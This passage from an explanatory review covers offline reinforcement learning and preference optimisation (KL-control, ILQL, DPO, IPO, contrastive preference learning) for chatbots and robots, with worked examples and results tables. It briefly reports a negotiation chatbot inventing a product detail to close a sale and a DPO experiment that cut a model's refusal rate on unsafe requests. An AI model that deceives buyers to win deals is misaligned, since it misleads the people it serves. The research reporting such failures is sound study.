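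Finally, the researchers made the estimates of future reward deliberately pessimistic. They ran the network five times with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and kept the lowest of the five estimates. This lowers the estimate only slightly when the five agree, as they tend to for well-covered replies, but lowers it a lot when they vary widely. The method took less computation than the usual precaution of training additional networks and comparing their estimates.

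### Two rounds of live tests

The 40-odd chatbots were recurrent neural networks trained on film dialogue and casual Reddit conversations. They were small by current standards, with about 77 million parameters in the main baseline. People talked to them on a public website, where they could vote individual replies up or down. This produced 14,232 exchanges for the first study and 46,061 for the second. After removing profanity, single-character messages and invalid input, the researchers had 45,179 left.

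Software then scored the reactions. It estimated the sentiment of each user's message with a model trained to predict emojis in tweets, and counted strings such as "ha" to detect laughter. Other rewards measured the similarity between the user's message and the chatbot's reply, the length of the conversation, and whether the chatbot asked questions. For the second study, Jaques and colleagues computed about 30 possible signals and used the votes to decide which to keep. They dropped conversation length because upvoted replies did not score higher on it.

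Training each chatbot on these rewards took about half an hour, compared with about six hours for the original imitation training. The reward training involved no live trials, but the researchers chatted with three saved versions of each chatbot to choose the best.

They then recruited 90 online workers for the 2019 study and 80 for the 2020 study. The workers talked to each chatbot for at least three turns in 2019 and six in 2020, then rated it from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, for a possible total of 5 to 35. The last two columns below come from the 2020 study. "Reactions" combines the automatic measures of how warmly people responded, with zero as the average.

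| Training | Total, 2019 | Total, 2020 | Diversity | Reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 18.59 | 16.03 | 4.05 | −0.04 |
| KL-control, ordinary update | 13.98 | 12.18 | 2.65 | 0.10 |
| KL-control, soft update | 14.67 | 11.30 | 2.30 | 0.25 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 10.58 | 10.17 | 3.22 | −0.20 |
| Q-learning with dropout minimum | 11.07 | 9.38 | 1.60 | −0.12 |
| Q-learning | 11.91 | 8.70 | 1.15 | 0.01 |

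KL-control clearly helped. In 2020 its better version scored 12.18, against 8.70 to 10.17 for the other offline methods, and users replied to it more warmly than to the imitation-trained chatbot. The other remedies made less difference to the ratings. Adding the dropout minimum to Q-learning lowered the total score in one study and raised it in the other, and the soft update scored higher than the ordinary one only in 2019.

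One of the rewards gave the chatbot half a point for using a question word and another half for a question mark. Without a prior, the chatbot trained with plain Q-learning asked a question in every reply and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, producing lines such as "where did you say to me?". The KL-control chatbots kept to more realistic sentences and became more polite, supportive and cheerful.

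However, people preferred the chatbot that had only learned to imitate. In 2020 they gave it a score of 16.03 (95% confidence interval about 14.1 to 18.0), while the interval for the best KL-control chatbot was about 10.6 to 13.8. They also found the imitation chatbot more varied and voted for its replies more often. The imitation baseline in the 2019 column, which the researchers published only in 2020, had an even larger lead. Jaques and colleagues noted in a footnote to the original paper that their method improved reactions but not quality ratings.

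Jaques and colleagues attribute the lower ratings mainly to repetition. They suggest that, with so little data, the chatbots settled on a narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards in the records. The ratings fit this explanation, since the largest gap was in diversity. The researchers also acknowledge that their rewards didn't capture everything that makes a conversation good, and argue that some organisations may accept lower ratings in return for a chatbot that is reliably polite.

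### Which reactions to learn from

The researchers also trained chatbots on one reward at a time, with all four remedies in place. The table gives each chatbot's total rating with a 95% confidence interval.

| Reward | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| User sentiment | 15.40 ± 1.49 | 14.40 ± 2.25 |
| Manual votes | 13.00 ± 1.65 | 14.53 ± 1.96 |
| User laughter | 12.98 ± 1.60 | 14.28 ± 1.96 |
| Asking questions | 14.71 ± 1.63 | 14.05 ± 2.14 |
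| Avoiding repetition | | 15.48 ± 1.97 |

Both papers conclude that implicit signals work better than votes, but the ratings only weakly support this. In 2019, user sentiment scored 2.4 points higher than votes, but the intervals overlap. In 2020, votes had a slightly higher total than user sentiment. The 2020 conclusion is based only on the question about quality, where sentiment scored 2.60 and votes 2.53, each with a margin of error of about half a point.

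A better practical argument for implicit signals is that software can score every message people write, whereas people rarely voted, even though the researchers had asked them to. A cheerful message may not mean that the reply was good, but that is a separate problem, and it also affects feedback from deployed assistants.

The best single reward in 2020 was for avoiding repetition, which didn't involve human reactions. The chatbot trained only on that reward scored 15.48, close to the imitation baseline's 16.03, which supports the researchers' explanation for the low ratings. A chatbot trained by the same method on all the rewards together scored 11.30, below every chatbot trained on a single reward. The way the researchers combined the rewards may therefore have done as much harm as the shortage of data.

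The same method did better when the reward was exact. Jaques and colleagues tested it on two simple control problems, balancing a pole on a moving cart and swinging up a jointed pendulum. They varied the quality of the records, from an expert's actions to those of a system that acted at random 30% of the time. Their method outperformed behavioural cloning, Q-learning and batch-constrained Q-learning. On the pole task it also outperformed the system that had produced the records. Behavioural cloning did worse when the records were poor. Q-learning failed when the records came only from an expert, because they covered too few situations.

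### Conversations with a measurable goal

Some conversations have goals that are almost as easy to score. *Hybrid Reinforcement/Supervised Learning of Dialogue Policies from Fixed Data Sets* (Henderson, Lemon and Georgila, 2008) used 1,683 conversations between people booking travel and eight automated systems. At each point, the program chose among 74 types of action, such as asking for the destination city, rather than writing sentences. The reward depended mostly on whether the user completed the booking and on a questionnaire, with a small deduction for each action the system took.

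They faced the same problem with unfamiliar actions and solved it by giving each action the score

$$S(s,a)\,\big(Q(s,a) - u\big)$$

where $S(s,a)$ is the estimated probability that the recorded systems would take the action and $u$ is the reward assumed for situations outside the data. A very low $u$ makes the program choose whatever was most common. For the parcel shop, the rule selects the stock apology when $u$ is below −0.1, the request for the order number when $u$ is between −0.1 and 0.3, and the offer to trace when $u$ is higher. The data thus restrain the policy, as the prior does in KL-control, but the rule picks a single reply instead of a mixture.

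Henderson and colleagues tested the program on simulated users, with a maximum score of 197. The version trained by pure reinforcement learning scored 34.9 and often asked for information that the user had already given. The pure imitation version scored 138.3 and the hybrid 140.3. The hybrid's advantage over imitation is statistically significant but small, even though the two chose different actions about a quarter of the time. Imitation also did better than the eight original systems, which averaged 127.1 when the researchers stopped counting at the first flight offer. The researchers explain this as a kind of majority vote, in which the systems' separate mistakes cancel out.

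A test with real users was also encouraging. Lemon, Georgila and Henderson adapted the learned policy to a tourist information service and tried it with 18 people in 180 conversations (*Evaluating Effectiveness and Portability of Reinforcement Learned Dialogue Strategies with Real Users*). Users felt they had completed their task 81.8% of the time with the learned policy, compared with 67.6% with a hand-coded system. The test did not include a policy trained by imitation, so we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from rewards.

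Verma, Fu and colleagues (2022) compared this approach directly with imitation in *CHAI*. Their chatbot learned to haggle over second-hand goods from recorded negotiations about 6,682 Craigslist advertisements. The program combined five replies from GPT-2, an early language model fine-tuned on the negotiations, with five possible prices. A separate network then estimated how good a deal each of the 25 combinations would lead to, and the program usually chose one of the better ones.

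Against five simulated buyers, the version with conservative Q-learning closed 88.7% of its deals and earned an average of 67% of the asking price, counting failed deals as zero. The language model alone closed 32.9% and earned 21%. Two simpler versions of the method earned 65%, which suggests that the exact form of caution mattered little when a language model proposed the replies. An older system that chose from hand-designed types of move earned 66%, so the new method's main advantage over it was needing far less manual design.

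People preferred the reward-trained chatbot this time. Sixteen volunteers negotiated twice with each of three systems and rated them on four five-point scales. The simplest reward-trained version scored 15.84 out of 20, and the language model alone scored 12.84. Volunteers rated the two similarly fluent, as expected since the same model generated the sentences for both, but they found the reward-trained version more coherent and more like a human negotiator.

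Two differences from Way Off-Policy learning probably contributed to this result. The sale price measured success directly, and the network chose between complete, fluent replies instead of rescoring every token. The comparison may also have put imitation at a disadvantage, because the researchers had replaced the prices in the language model's training text with a placeholder, and many of the model's mistakes concerned prices. In one conversation, a buyer offered $3,000 a month for a flat and the model proposed $2,200.

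However, a chatbot can negotiate a good price and still converse badly. In a sample negotiation, the reward-trained chatbot said that a phone came with a charger, which the advertisement never mentioned. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the reward did nothing to encourage truthfulness.

### Later methods

*Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022) introduced ILQL, which made this kind of training more like ordinary fine-tuning. ILQL adds two small outputs to a language model. One estimates $Q(s,a)$, the value of choosing a particular token, and the other estimates $V(s)$, the value of the text so far. The policy multiplies the original model's probability for each token by $e^{\eta(Q-V)}$, where $\eta$ controls the strength of the change. This policy has the same form as the KL-control optimum, a prior times an exponential.

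ILQL avoids overestimation partly by fitting $V$ to the values of recorded actions rather than taking a maximum over every possible token. It penalises estimates that are too low more heavily than those that are too high. For the shop, penalising low estimates nine times as heavily gives a value of 0.60, between the average of 0.36 and the best reply's 0.90. The estimate gives more weight to good replies but relies only on replies that someone sent. A further penalty lowers the estimates for actions outside the data.

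*On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (Sodhi, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compared ILQL with two simpler methods on three collections of customer-service and booking conversations. One method imitates only the replies with high rewards. The other, the Decision Transformer, is trained on every reply labelled with its reward, then given a high-reward label when in use. With yes-or-no rewards and plenty of data, both methods aim to reproduce the mix of replies that earned the high reward. For the parcel shop, the 36 replies that satisfied customers were 33% apologies, 42% requests and 25% offers to trace. Reproducing that mix would raise satisfaction from 36% to 50%, and neither method would need to estimate the value of a reply that staff never sent.

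In the retail customer-service data, the share of successful replies rose from 27.6% with ordinary imitation to 30.7% with selective cloning and 32.1% with the Decision Transformer. Gains on the other two datasets ranged from about one to five percentage points. In a human evaluation of 100 examples, judges rated the Decision Transformer's replies 2.85 out of 3 for relevance, compared with 2.62 for imitation. ILQL did best on the retail data when the researchers used it to choose among the imitation model's replies.

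These results provide little evidence about learning from reactions, because a reply counted as successful if its meaning was close enough to what the human agent had written. The reward therefore encouraged a looser form of imitation. Sodhi and colleagues wanted this because the same information can be worded in many ways, and ordinary imitation trains a model to match one wording exactly.

The Decision Transformer also beat PPO, a standard online method, on all three collections. PPO was unstable and needed a strong KL penalty, which limited its gains. But an online variant of the Decision Transformer, which collected new replies after each round, was ahead of the offline version by the fifth.

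All these methods struggle if the records contain few good examples. In *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024) tried to add more by inventing conversations. They started with 1,017 recorded attempts to persuade someone to donate up to $2 to a children's charity. A language model read each complete conversation and suggested better things the persuader could have said, since missed opportunities are easier to spot once the other person has replied. A second model, fine-tuned on the original records, wrote out how the conversation might have continued, and a third estimated the donation. The researchers expanded the data fivefold this way and trained a chatbot on it with ILQL.

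In the live test, fifteen people gave the new chatbot an average of $0.57, compared with $0.31 for a clone of the most successful human persuaders. A test this small can't establish much, because the donations varied widely, with a standard deviation of $0.75 for the new chatbot. Over 400 conversations with simulated donors, the averages were $0.85 and $0.42. A clone of the best invented conversations raised $0.51 from the simulated donors, which suggests that reinforcement learning added something beyond the extra data. However, the simulated donors were language models, half of them instructed to be unfriendly or sceptical, and they may not react as real people do. The invented conversations have the same weakness, since no human responded to the improved lines.

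Work since 2025 has moved towards simpler training. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) weights each example by its reward and otherwise trains much like supervised fine-tuning. With yes-or-no rewards, the basic version amounts to cloning the successful examples, as in the 33/42/25 mix above. The paper applies the method to chatbots that can ask clarifying questions before answering, and reports large gains in reward and language quality over supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. The training conversations were simulated, so the results are not evidence about learning from real people's reactions.

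Other researchers have continued to study the KL penalty. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) considers tasks in which the same action can lead to different situations, as when people reply differently to the same chatbot message.

*Grounded in Reality* (2025) again uses records of real conversations, this time led by experts. At each turn, its chatbot chooses a question and decides whether it has learned enough to stop. The records contain no scores, so the method infers the reward from what the experts did, as in inverse reinforcement learning. It therefore depends on the experts having asked good questions.

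## The case for training on stored comparisons

Way Off-Policy learning and its successors estimate how good each reply is, then look for a policy whose replies have high estimates. When an archive contains comparisons between replies, developers can skip the estimates and fit the policy to the comparisons directly. Much like supervised fine-tuning, this uses a fixed dataset and an ordinary loss function, without reinforcement learning or newly generated replies.

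The best-known method of this kind for language models is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). To show why imitation isn't enough, they give the example of a misconception that half the population believes, which a model should know about but shouldn't repeat in half of its answers.

### Deriving the DPO loss

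DPO has the same aim as KL-control, so the best policy for a reward $r(x,y)$ is also the same:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $\beta$ replaces $c$, and $Z(x)$ is the normaliser, as before. Normally one starts with a reward and looks for the policy. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\, g^*(y) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad g^*(y) = \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

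The quantity $g^*(y)$ is the log-probability that a response gains when the best policy replaces the reference model. The normaliser is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute for a language model. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. If $y_w$ is the response that won the vote and $y_l$ the one that lost, the chance of that vote is

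$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g^*(y_w) - g^*(y_l)\,]\big)$$

Training replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, and adjusts it to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. If $g_\theta$ is the gain in log-probability under this model, the DPO loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g_\theta(y_w) - g_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$. Training starts from the reference model, so both gains are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. After some training, the preferred response has gained 1 nat of log-probability, making it about 2.7 times as likely as before, and the rejected one has lost 2 nats, making it about a seventh as likely. The gap has widened by 3 nats. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives 0.3, and the loss falls to $-\log \sigma(0.3) = 0.554$.

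The size of each adjustment depends on how wrong the model still is about the pair. It is proportional to $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ at the start and to $\sigma(-0.3) = 0.43$ after the change above. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

In the parcel shop, the apology had a strength of 0.25, the request 1 and the offer to trace 9. With unlimited votes, $\beta = 1$ and the staff's policy as the reference, DPO multiplies each reply's share by its strength and rescales. The result is 11% apologies, 22% requests and 67% offers to trace, which would satisfy 73% of customers. With $\beta = 0.1$, the model would offer to trace almost every time.

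Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than a standard reinforcement learning method, and matched or improved on that method's quality in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. Its loss also doesn't depend on where the responses came from. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out that this makes DPO appealing when another model wrote them. The same paper cautions that no theorem guarantees how much a lower loss will raise the expected reward.

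### Fine-tuning on preferred responses only

A simpler way to use the same archive is to discard the losing responses and fine-tune on the winners. This is still behavioural cloning, with the judges choosing the demonstrations. It often serves as a preliminary step. For instance, when the model that produced the responses isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues create a reference model for DPO by training on the preferred responses.

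Suppose judges compare pairs of different replies, sampled at the rates the shop's staff sent them, and vote as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The winners would be 14% apologies, 54% requests for the order number and 32% offers to trace. A model trained to imitate the winners would satisfy 58% of customers, compared with 36% for the staff. But it would request the order number more often than it offered to trace, even though judges prefer the offer in 90% of votes between the two. The request wins so often because it is usually compared with the apology.

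Cloning can't correct for this because it ignores the rejected responses. It treats a request that beat an apology the same as one that beat an offer to trace. In DPO, the first comparison lowers the probability of the apology, while the second lowers the probability of the offer.

### IPO and one-sided votes

Real archives often contain only one vote per pair. The preferred response then has a recorded win rate of 100%, which the Bradley–Terry model can match only with an infinite difference in reward. DPO's loss therefore keeps falling as the gap between the two responses widens, whatever the value of $\beta$. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes Azar and colleagues' criticism that, as a result, DPO may restrain the policy too little, so that the policy ends up giving the same answer every time.

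Azar and colleagues' alternative is identity preference optimisation (IPO). It changes the reward to the probability that a response would beat one drawn at random from the reference model, as Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Explicit Preference Optimization*. This number can't exceed 1, so a run of one-sided votes can't overwhelm the penalty. In terms of the same gains, the loss for a pair becomes

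$$\left(g_\theta(y_w) - g_\theta(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the target is a gap of 5 nats, and going beyond it raises the loss. In the worked pair above, the gap widened by 3 nats, which would reduce the IPO loss from 25 to 4. The next table shows how far each method would move a single pair of responses, considered on its own, for different vote splits.

| Share of votes won by one response | Best gap for DPO | Best gap for IPO |
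|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13.9 nats | 3.0 nats |
| 97.3% | 35.8 nats | 4.7 nats |
| 100% | No limit | 5.0 nats |

For the whole shop, IPO with $\beta = 0.1$ would produce about 2% apologies, 17% requests and 81% offers to trace, whereas DPO would almost entirely drop the apologies and requests. But $\beta$ values aren't directly comparable between the two methods. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that DPO needs a higher $\beta$ than IPO to keep the model equally close to the reference.

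IPO also does not rely on the Bradley–Terry assumption. It can handle judges who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because each response still has a definite chance of being preferred to a randomly chosen alternative. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes an artificial test in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not.

The fixed target can be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) observes that IPO aims for the same improvement over the reference model even where that model is badly wrong. If the reference model made the rejected response 1,000 times as likely as the preferred one, an improvement of 5 nats would still leave the rejected response nearly seven times as likely.

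### Why both responses can become less likely

Training on comparisons often lowers the probability of even the preferred response. Both losses depend only on the gap between the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities. Lowering the preferred response's log-probability by 1 nat and the rejected one's by 4 therefore gives the same DPO loss (0.554 at β = 0.1) as raising the preferred one's by 1 and lowering the rejected one's by 2.

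When training lowers the probability of both responses in a comparison, the loss does not control which other responses become more likely. If the shop's model offered a postage refund half the time and divided the other half among the three known replies in the proportions 11, 22 and 67, its DPO loss would be exactly the same as if it never offered refunds and used the three replies in the same proportions, because no comparison mentions refunds. KL-control would penalise the refunds heavily if the reference model rarely offered them. The offline losses are derived from the same penalty, but during training they measure departures from the reference model only on the stored responses. *Generalized Preference Optimization* includes an example in which reducing the offline penalty doesn't reduce the KL divergence.

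The loss may even encourage this fall in probability. If a preferred response starts with a probability of 60%, its log-probability can rise by at most about 0.5 nats, while the rejected response's can fall without limit. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the rejected response can therefore dominate training, and that probability moves to responses outside the data when the pair's combined probability falls.

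Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed that this can go badly even with very simple data. They had three small language models reply to statements with a single token. After fine-tuning on the preferred token, they trained each model with DPO on one prompt. The table gives the preferred token's probability before training and at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts.

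| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Other tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another form of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

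The change in the first row is harmless, since a differently spelled "yes" means the same thing. In the other three rows, training the model to prefer one of two similar answers made the opposite answer more likely.

This happens because of how a language model scores tokens. Each token has a list of numbers, and its score is higher when the list matches the model's internal state. DPO moves that state in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's. Suppose, for simplicity, that each list is a single number measuring negativity, with −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". Preferring "No" to "Never" moves the state by 1 − 2 = −1, towards less negativity. The score of "Never" falls by 2, the score of "No" falls by 1 and the score of "Yes" rises by 1. "No" has gained on "Never", as intended, but the model now outputs "Yes".

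The same thing happened in a more serious setting when Razin and colleagues used comparisons to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Based on their theory, they removed the pairs whose two responses were most alike, measured by the model's internal states rather than by wording. This filtering prevented the drop and worked better than adding an imitation term to the loss. The single-token problem also appeared with IPO, so a bounded target does not fully solve it.

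*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the same effect on unseen data, where the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses fell dramatically, as they did in training. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that the starting model matters, because a third response that fine-tuning had already made likely can gain probability at the expense of both. In 2026, Chen, Chen and colleagues still called the problem critical in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*. They prefer to keep similar pairs, which may still contain useful information, and search for small changes to the model that make the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely.

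### What theorists have proved since 2025

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, give conditions under which these methods work. They bound the KL divergence between the learned policy and an ideal one, which for DPO is the KL-control optimum if people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. The bound is tighter when the stored responses cover those the ideal policy would produce, and when the loss is strongly curved, meaning it rises steeply on either side of its lowest point.

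DPO's loss is nearly flat once the gap is large. With $\beta = 0.1$, gaps of 60 and 80 nats give losses of 0.0025 and 0.0003, so the data barely help distinguish between two models whose odds differ by a factor of almost 500 million. IPO's squared loss has the same curvature at every gap, but Agarwal and colleagues concede that the model of voting behind it is less realistic than Bradley–Terry.

They also compared the two losses by training a model with 770 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using another language model as the judge. DPO's summaries improved for about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while IPO's improved at a similar rate and stayed good. By the end, the average gap was 73 nats with DPO and under 5 with IPO. Both methods lowered the probability of both preferred and rejected summaries, but IPO lowered it only mildly. The experiment covers only one task and one small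 model. Stopping DPO early would also have avoided the collapse, if someone was checking the summaries during training.

Another problem is that the derivation assumes training can choose any policy, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes. A real network can represent only some policies. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) proves that when the network cannot represent the ideal policy, DPO can reverse the order of preferences and even lower the average reward. This can happen even with unlimited votes that follow Bradley–Terry perfectly and a reference model that covers all responses equally. The analysis relies on an approximation that is accurate when $\beta$ is large.

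The result also depends on how often each pair appears in the data. Suppose the shop's network could make the request more likely than the apology only by making the offer to trace less likely. If nearly all the votes were between the request and the apology, minimizing the loss would make the offer, which is the best reply, less likely. This would happen even though the judges had voted correctly, and more votes of the same kind wouldn't prevent it.

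Hu and colleagues prove that a broad family of losses, including DPO and IPO, can't improve a model only where it needs improvement. If training brings the model closer to the ideal on prompts where the reference model was weak, it must take the model further from the ideal where the reference was already perfect. DPO and IPO each start at the same value on every prompt, and in practice both can always fall further if the model moves away from the reference. Hu and colleagues propose a loss with explicit penalties that avoids this tradeoff, and report that judges prefer the resulting responses to those from DPO-style training.

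Whether the theorem describes a real fault depends on what counts as ideal. For Hu and colleagues, the ideal policy gives each answer in proportion to how strongly people prefer it. If the shop's staff already used the three replies in proportion to their strengths, 88% of replies would be offers to trace. DPO with $\beta = 1$ would increase that to 99%. The new policy would be further from the proportional one, but it would satisfy 89% of customers instead of 84%. Someone who values variety would consider that change a loss, but someone who only wants satisfied customers would prefer it.

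This theory is still developing. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) studies the more basic question of how accurately a model trained with DPO can predict the preferences it learned from.

### What people compare when they watch a robot

A judge who compares two chatbot answers normally sees each one in full. Robotics researchers usually show people short clips from longer tasks, as Christiano and colleagues did. They usually assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward, but this can be wrong when clips end before the task does.

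Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step it takes, and starts 5 steps from its goal. In one clip it takes 2 steps towards the goal, and in another it takes 2 steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that votes will split evenly, even though almost everyone would prefer the first clip.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposed that people judge clips by regret, meaning how much the robot's choices cost compared with the best it could have done. Where actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

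$$V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the highest total reward obtainable from situation $s$ onwards. At the start, $V^*$ is −5. The robot that moved towards the goal has 3 steps left, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The other robot has 7 steps left and a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model puts the difference into the same logistic function as Bradley–Terry and predicts that the first clip wins $\sigma(4)$, or 98%, of votes. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) use a pair of clips with the same totals and regrets in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*.

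The 2022 paper found that regret predicted real people's choices better than total reward did. The two models make the same predictions when actions have predictable results and both clips start in the same situation and run to the end of the task. The distinction therefore matters less when people compare complete replies to the same prompt.

Assuming that people vote according to total reward may do little harm even if they vote according to regret. Knox and colleagues prove that, in this case, the reward model learns each action's advantage, which is how far the action falls short of the best one. Using the exact advantage as a reward leaves the best policies unchanged. Errors in the learned advantage can cause trouble, however, and the reinforcement learning that follows is unnecessary because the advantages already show which action to take.

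Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, therefore skip the reward model. They use a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards varied behaviour, with a weight $\alpha$. In that setting, the advantage of an action equals $\alpha$ times its log-probability under the best policy. Putting this into the regret model gives the chance that a judge prefers clip $\sigma^+$ to clip $\sigma^-$:

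$$P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-) = \sigma\!\left(\alpha\sum_{t} \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t^+ \mid s_t^+) - \alpha\sum_{t} \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t^- \mid s_t^-)\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and the $\sigma$ outside the brackets is the logistic function. Training adjusts the policy to make the recorded votes likely, as in DPO. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is the special case in which each clip is a single action and both clips start in the same situation.

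As with DPO, many policies fit the preferences equally well, and some of them give high probability to actions that appear nowhere in the data. Hejna and colleagues address this by multiplying the rejected clip's sum by a number between 0 and 1. Lowering the probabilities of both clips by the same factor then raises the loss instead of leaving it unchanged.

### Robot experiments with stored comparisons

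Hejna and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot arm tasks, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. For each task, they recorded 2,500 attempts by policies that succeeded about half the time and cut them into clips of 64 steps. They labeled the preferred clip in each pair using regret estimates from a policy that had mastered the task. The dense dataset included every pair among 2,500 clips, while the sparse dataset had only 10,000 comparisons among 20,000 clips.

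They compared contrastive preference learning with two other ways of using the same data. The first trained a policy to imitate all the clips, then fine-tuned it on the preferred ones. The second fitted a reward model, then applied an offline reinforcement learning method. The figures are average success rates over the six tasks, in per cent.

| Data | Cloning, then preferred clips only | Reward model and offline RL | Contrastive preference learning |
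|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's exact state, dense | 51.3 | 56.2 | 66.6 |
| Robot's exact state, sparse | 51.4 | 63.1 | 67.9 |
| Camera images, dense | 53.3 | 61.5 | 64.5 |
| Camera images, sparse | 53.9 | 64.9 | 65.4 |

Contrastive preference learning did better than cloning on every task with every kind of data. Choosing better demonstrations would not have closed the gap, since cloning only the best 10% of attempts, as measured by the true reward, averaged just 48%. The rejected clips clearly contained useful information. The advantage over the reward model was smaller, and nearly disappeared with images and sparse votes. Contrastive preference learning was still much simpler, and with images it trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and used less than a quarter of the parameters.

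The votes in this experiment suited the method because a program generated them from the same regret model that the method assumes. The dense data also contained 3.1 million comparisons, far more than people could make one at a time.

A test with real human comparisons gave mixed results. Hejna and colleagues used existing recordings of simulated walking and hopping robots, with either 100 or 500 human comparisons. These were too few to train on directly, so they first fitted a model to predict which of two whole clips a person would prefer, then used it to label many more pairs. They mainly compared their method with the Preference Transformer, which learns a reward model and then applies offline reinforcement learning.

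| Recordings | Preference Transformer | Contrastive preference learning |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium and expert | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, medium replay | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, medium replay | 78.9 | 72.4 |

Contrastive preference learning won clearly on one dataset and lost badly on another. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the votes in the bad case didn't reflect regret, because a single person supplied them using rules planned in advance. That is plausible, but it also shows that the method depends on how the judge decides. The comparison did not include a policy trained by imitation, so it doesn't show whether a few hundred human votes are enough to improve on one.

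*Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Srinivasan and Knottenbelt, 2025) applies DPO's mathematics to recordings that contain rewards but no human votes. The method estimates the long-term value of each action, $Q(s,a)$, and separately learns how likely each action was in the recordings. It then draws two actions from the current policy and adjusts their probabilities so that the gap between them matches a target computed from both estimates. Comparing two actions cancels the normaliser, as in DPO. With the settings used in the main experiments, the target policy is the recorded behaviour multiplied by $e^{Q}$, which has the same form as the KL-control optimum. The "preference" in the name refers to favouring actions that were common in the data.

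The researchers compared the method with behavioural cloning on three simulated robots that acted from camera images. Each cell below gives the score for behavioural cloning, then the score for the new method.

| Task | Mixed data | Medium data | Medium and expert data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 16.5 / 45.0 | 40.9 / 50.7 | 47.7 / 97.4 |
| Running "cheetah" | 25.0 / 45.0 | 51.6 / 55.3 | 57.5 / 62.7 |
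| Walking humanoid | 18.8 / 18.3 | 13.5 / 9.0 | 17.2 / 13.3 |

The new method beat cloning on the two simpler robots, in some cases by a wide margin. On the humanoid, the hardest to control, cloning matched it on one dataset and beat it on the other two. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt also report higher scores than several methods that learn from labelled comparisons. On the hardest maze, for example, their method scored 72.1 and the Preference Transformer scored 19.6. Those methods had to infer the goal from the labels, whereas this one received the true rewards, so part of the gap reflects the extra information in rewards.

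Other work has built on contrastive preference learning. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses a version with a KL term as background for learning safe behaviour from fixed datasets. It gives two reasons for avoiding a separate reward model: total reward describes human preferences poorly, and the reinforcement learning stage is computationally difficult.

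## Whether imitation reproduces only the most common behaviour

Most of these experiments used cloning as the baseline, and cloning is often criticised for reproducing only the modal behaviour, the most common action in the record. For the parcel shop, that would mean sending every customer the stock apology, which satisfies 20% of customers, whereas the staff's own mix of replies satisfies 36%. The criticism is right about some systems but not others, depending on the loss, which policies the model can represent, and how the system turns its learned probabilities into an action.

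### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The KL divergence between two distributions depends on which one comes first. If $p(a)$ is the demonstrator's probability of an action and $\pi(a)$ is the learner's, the two versions are

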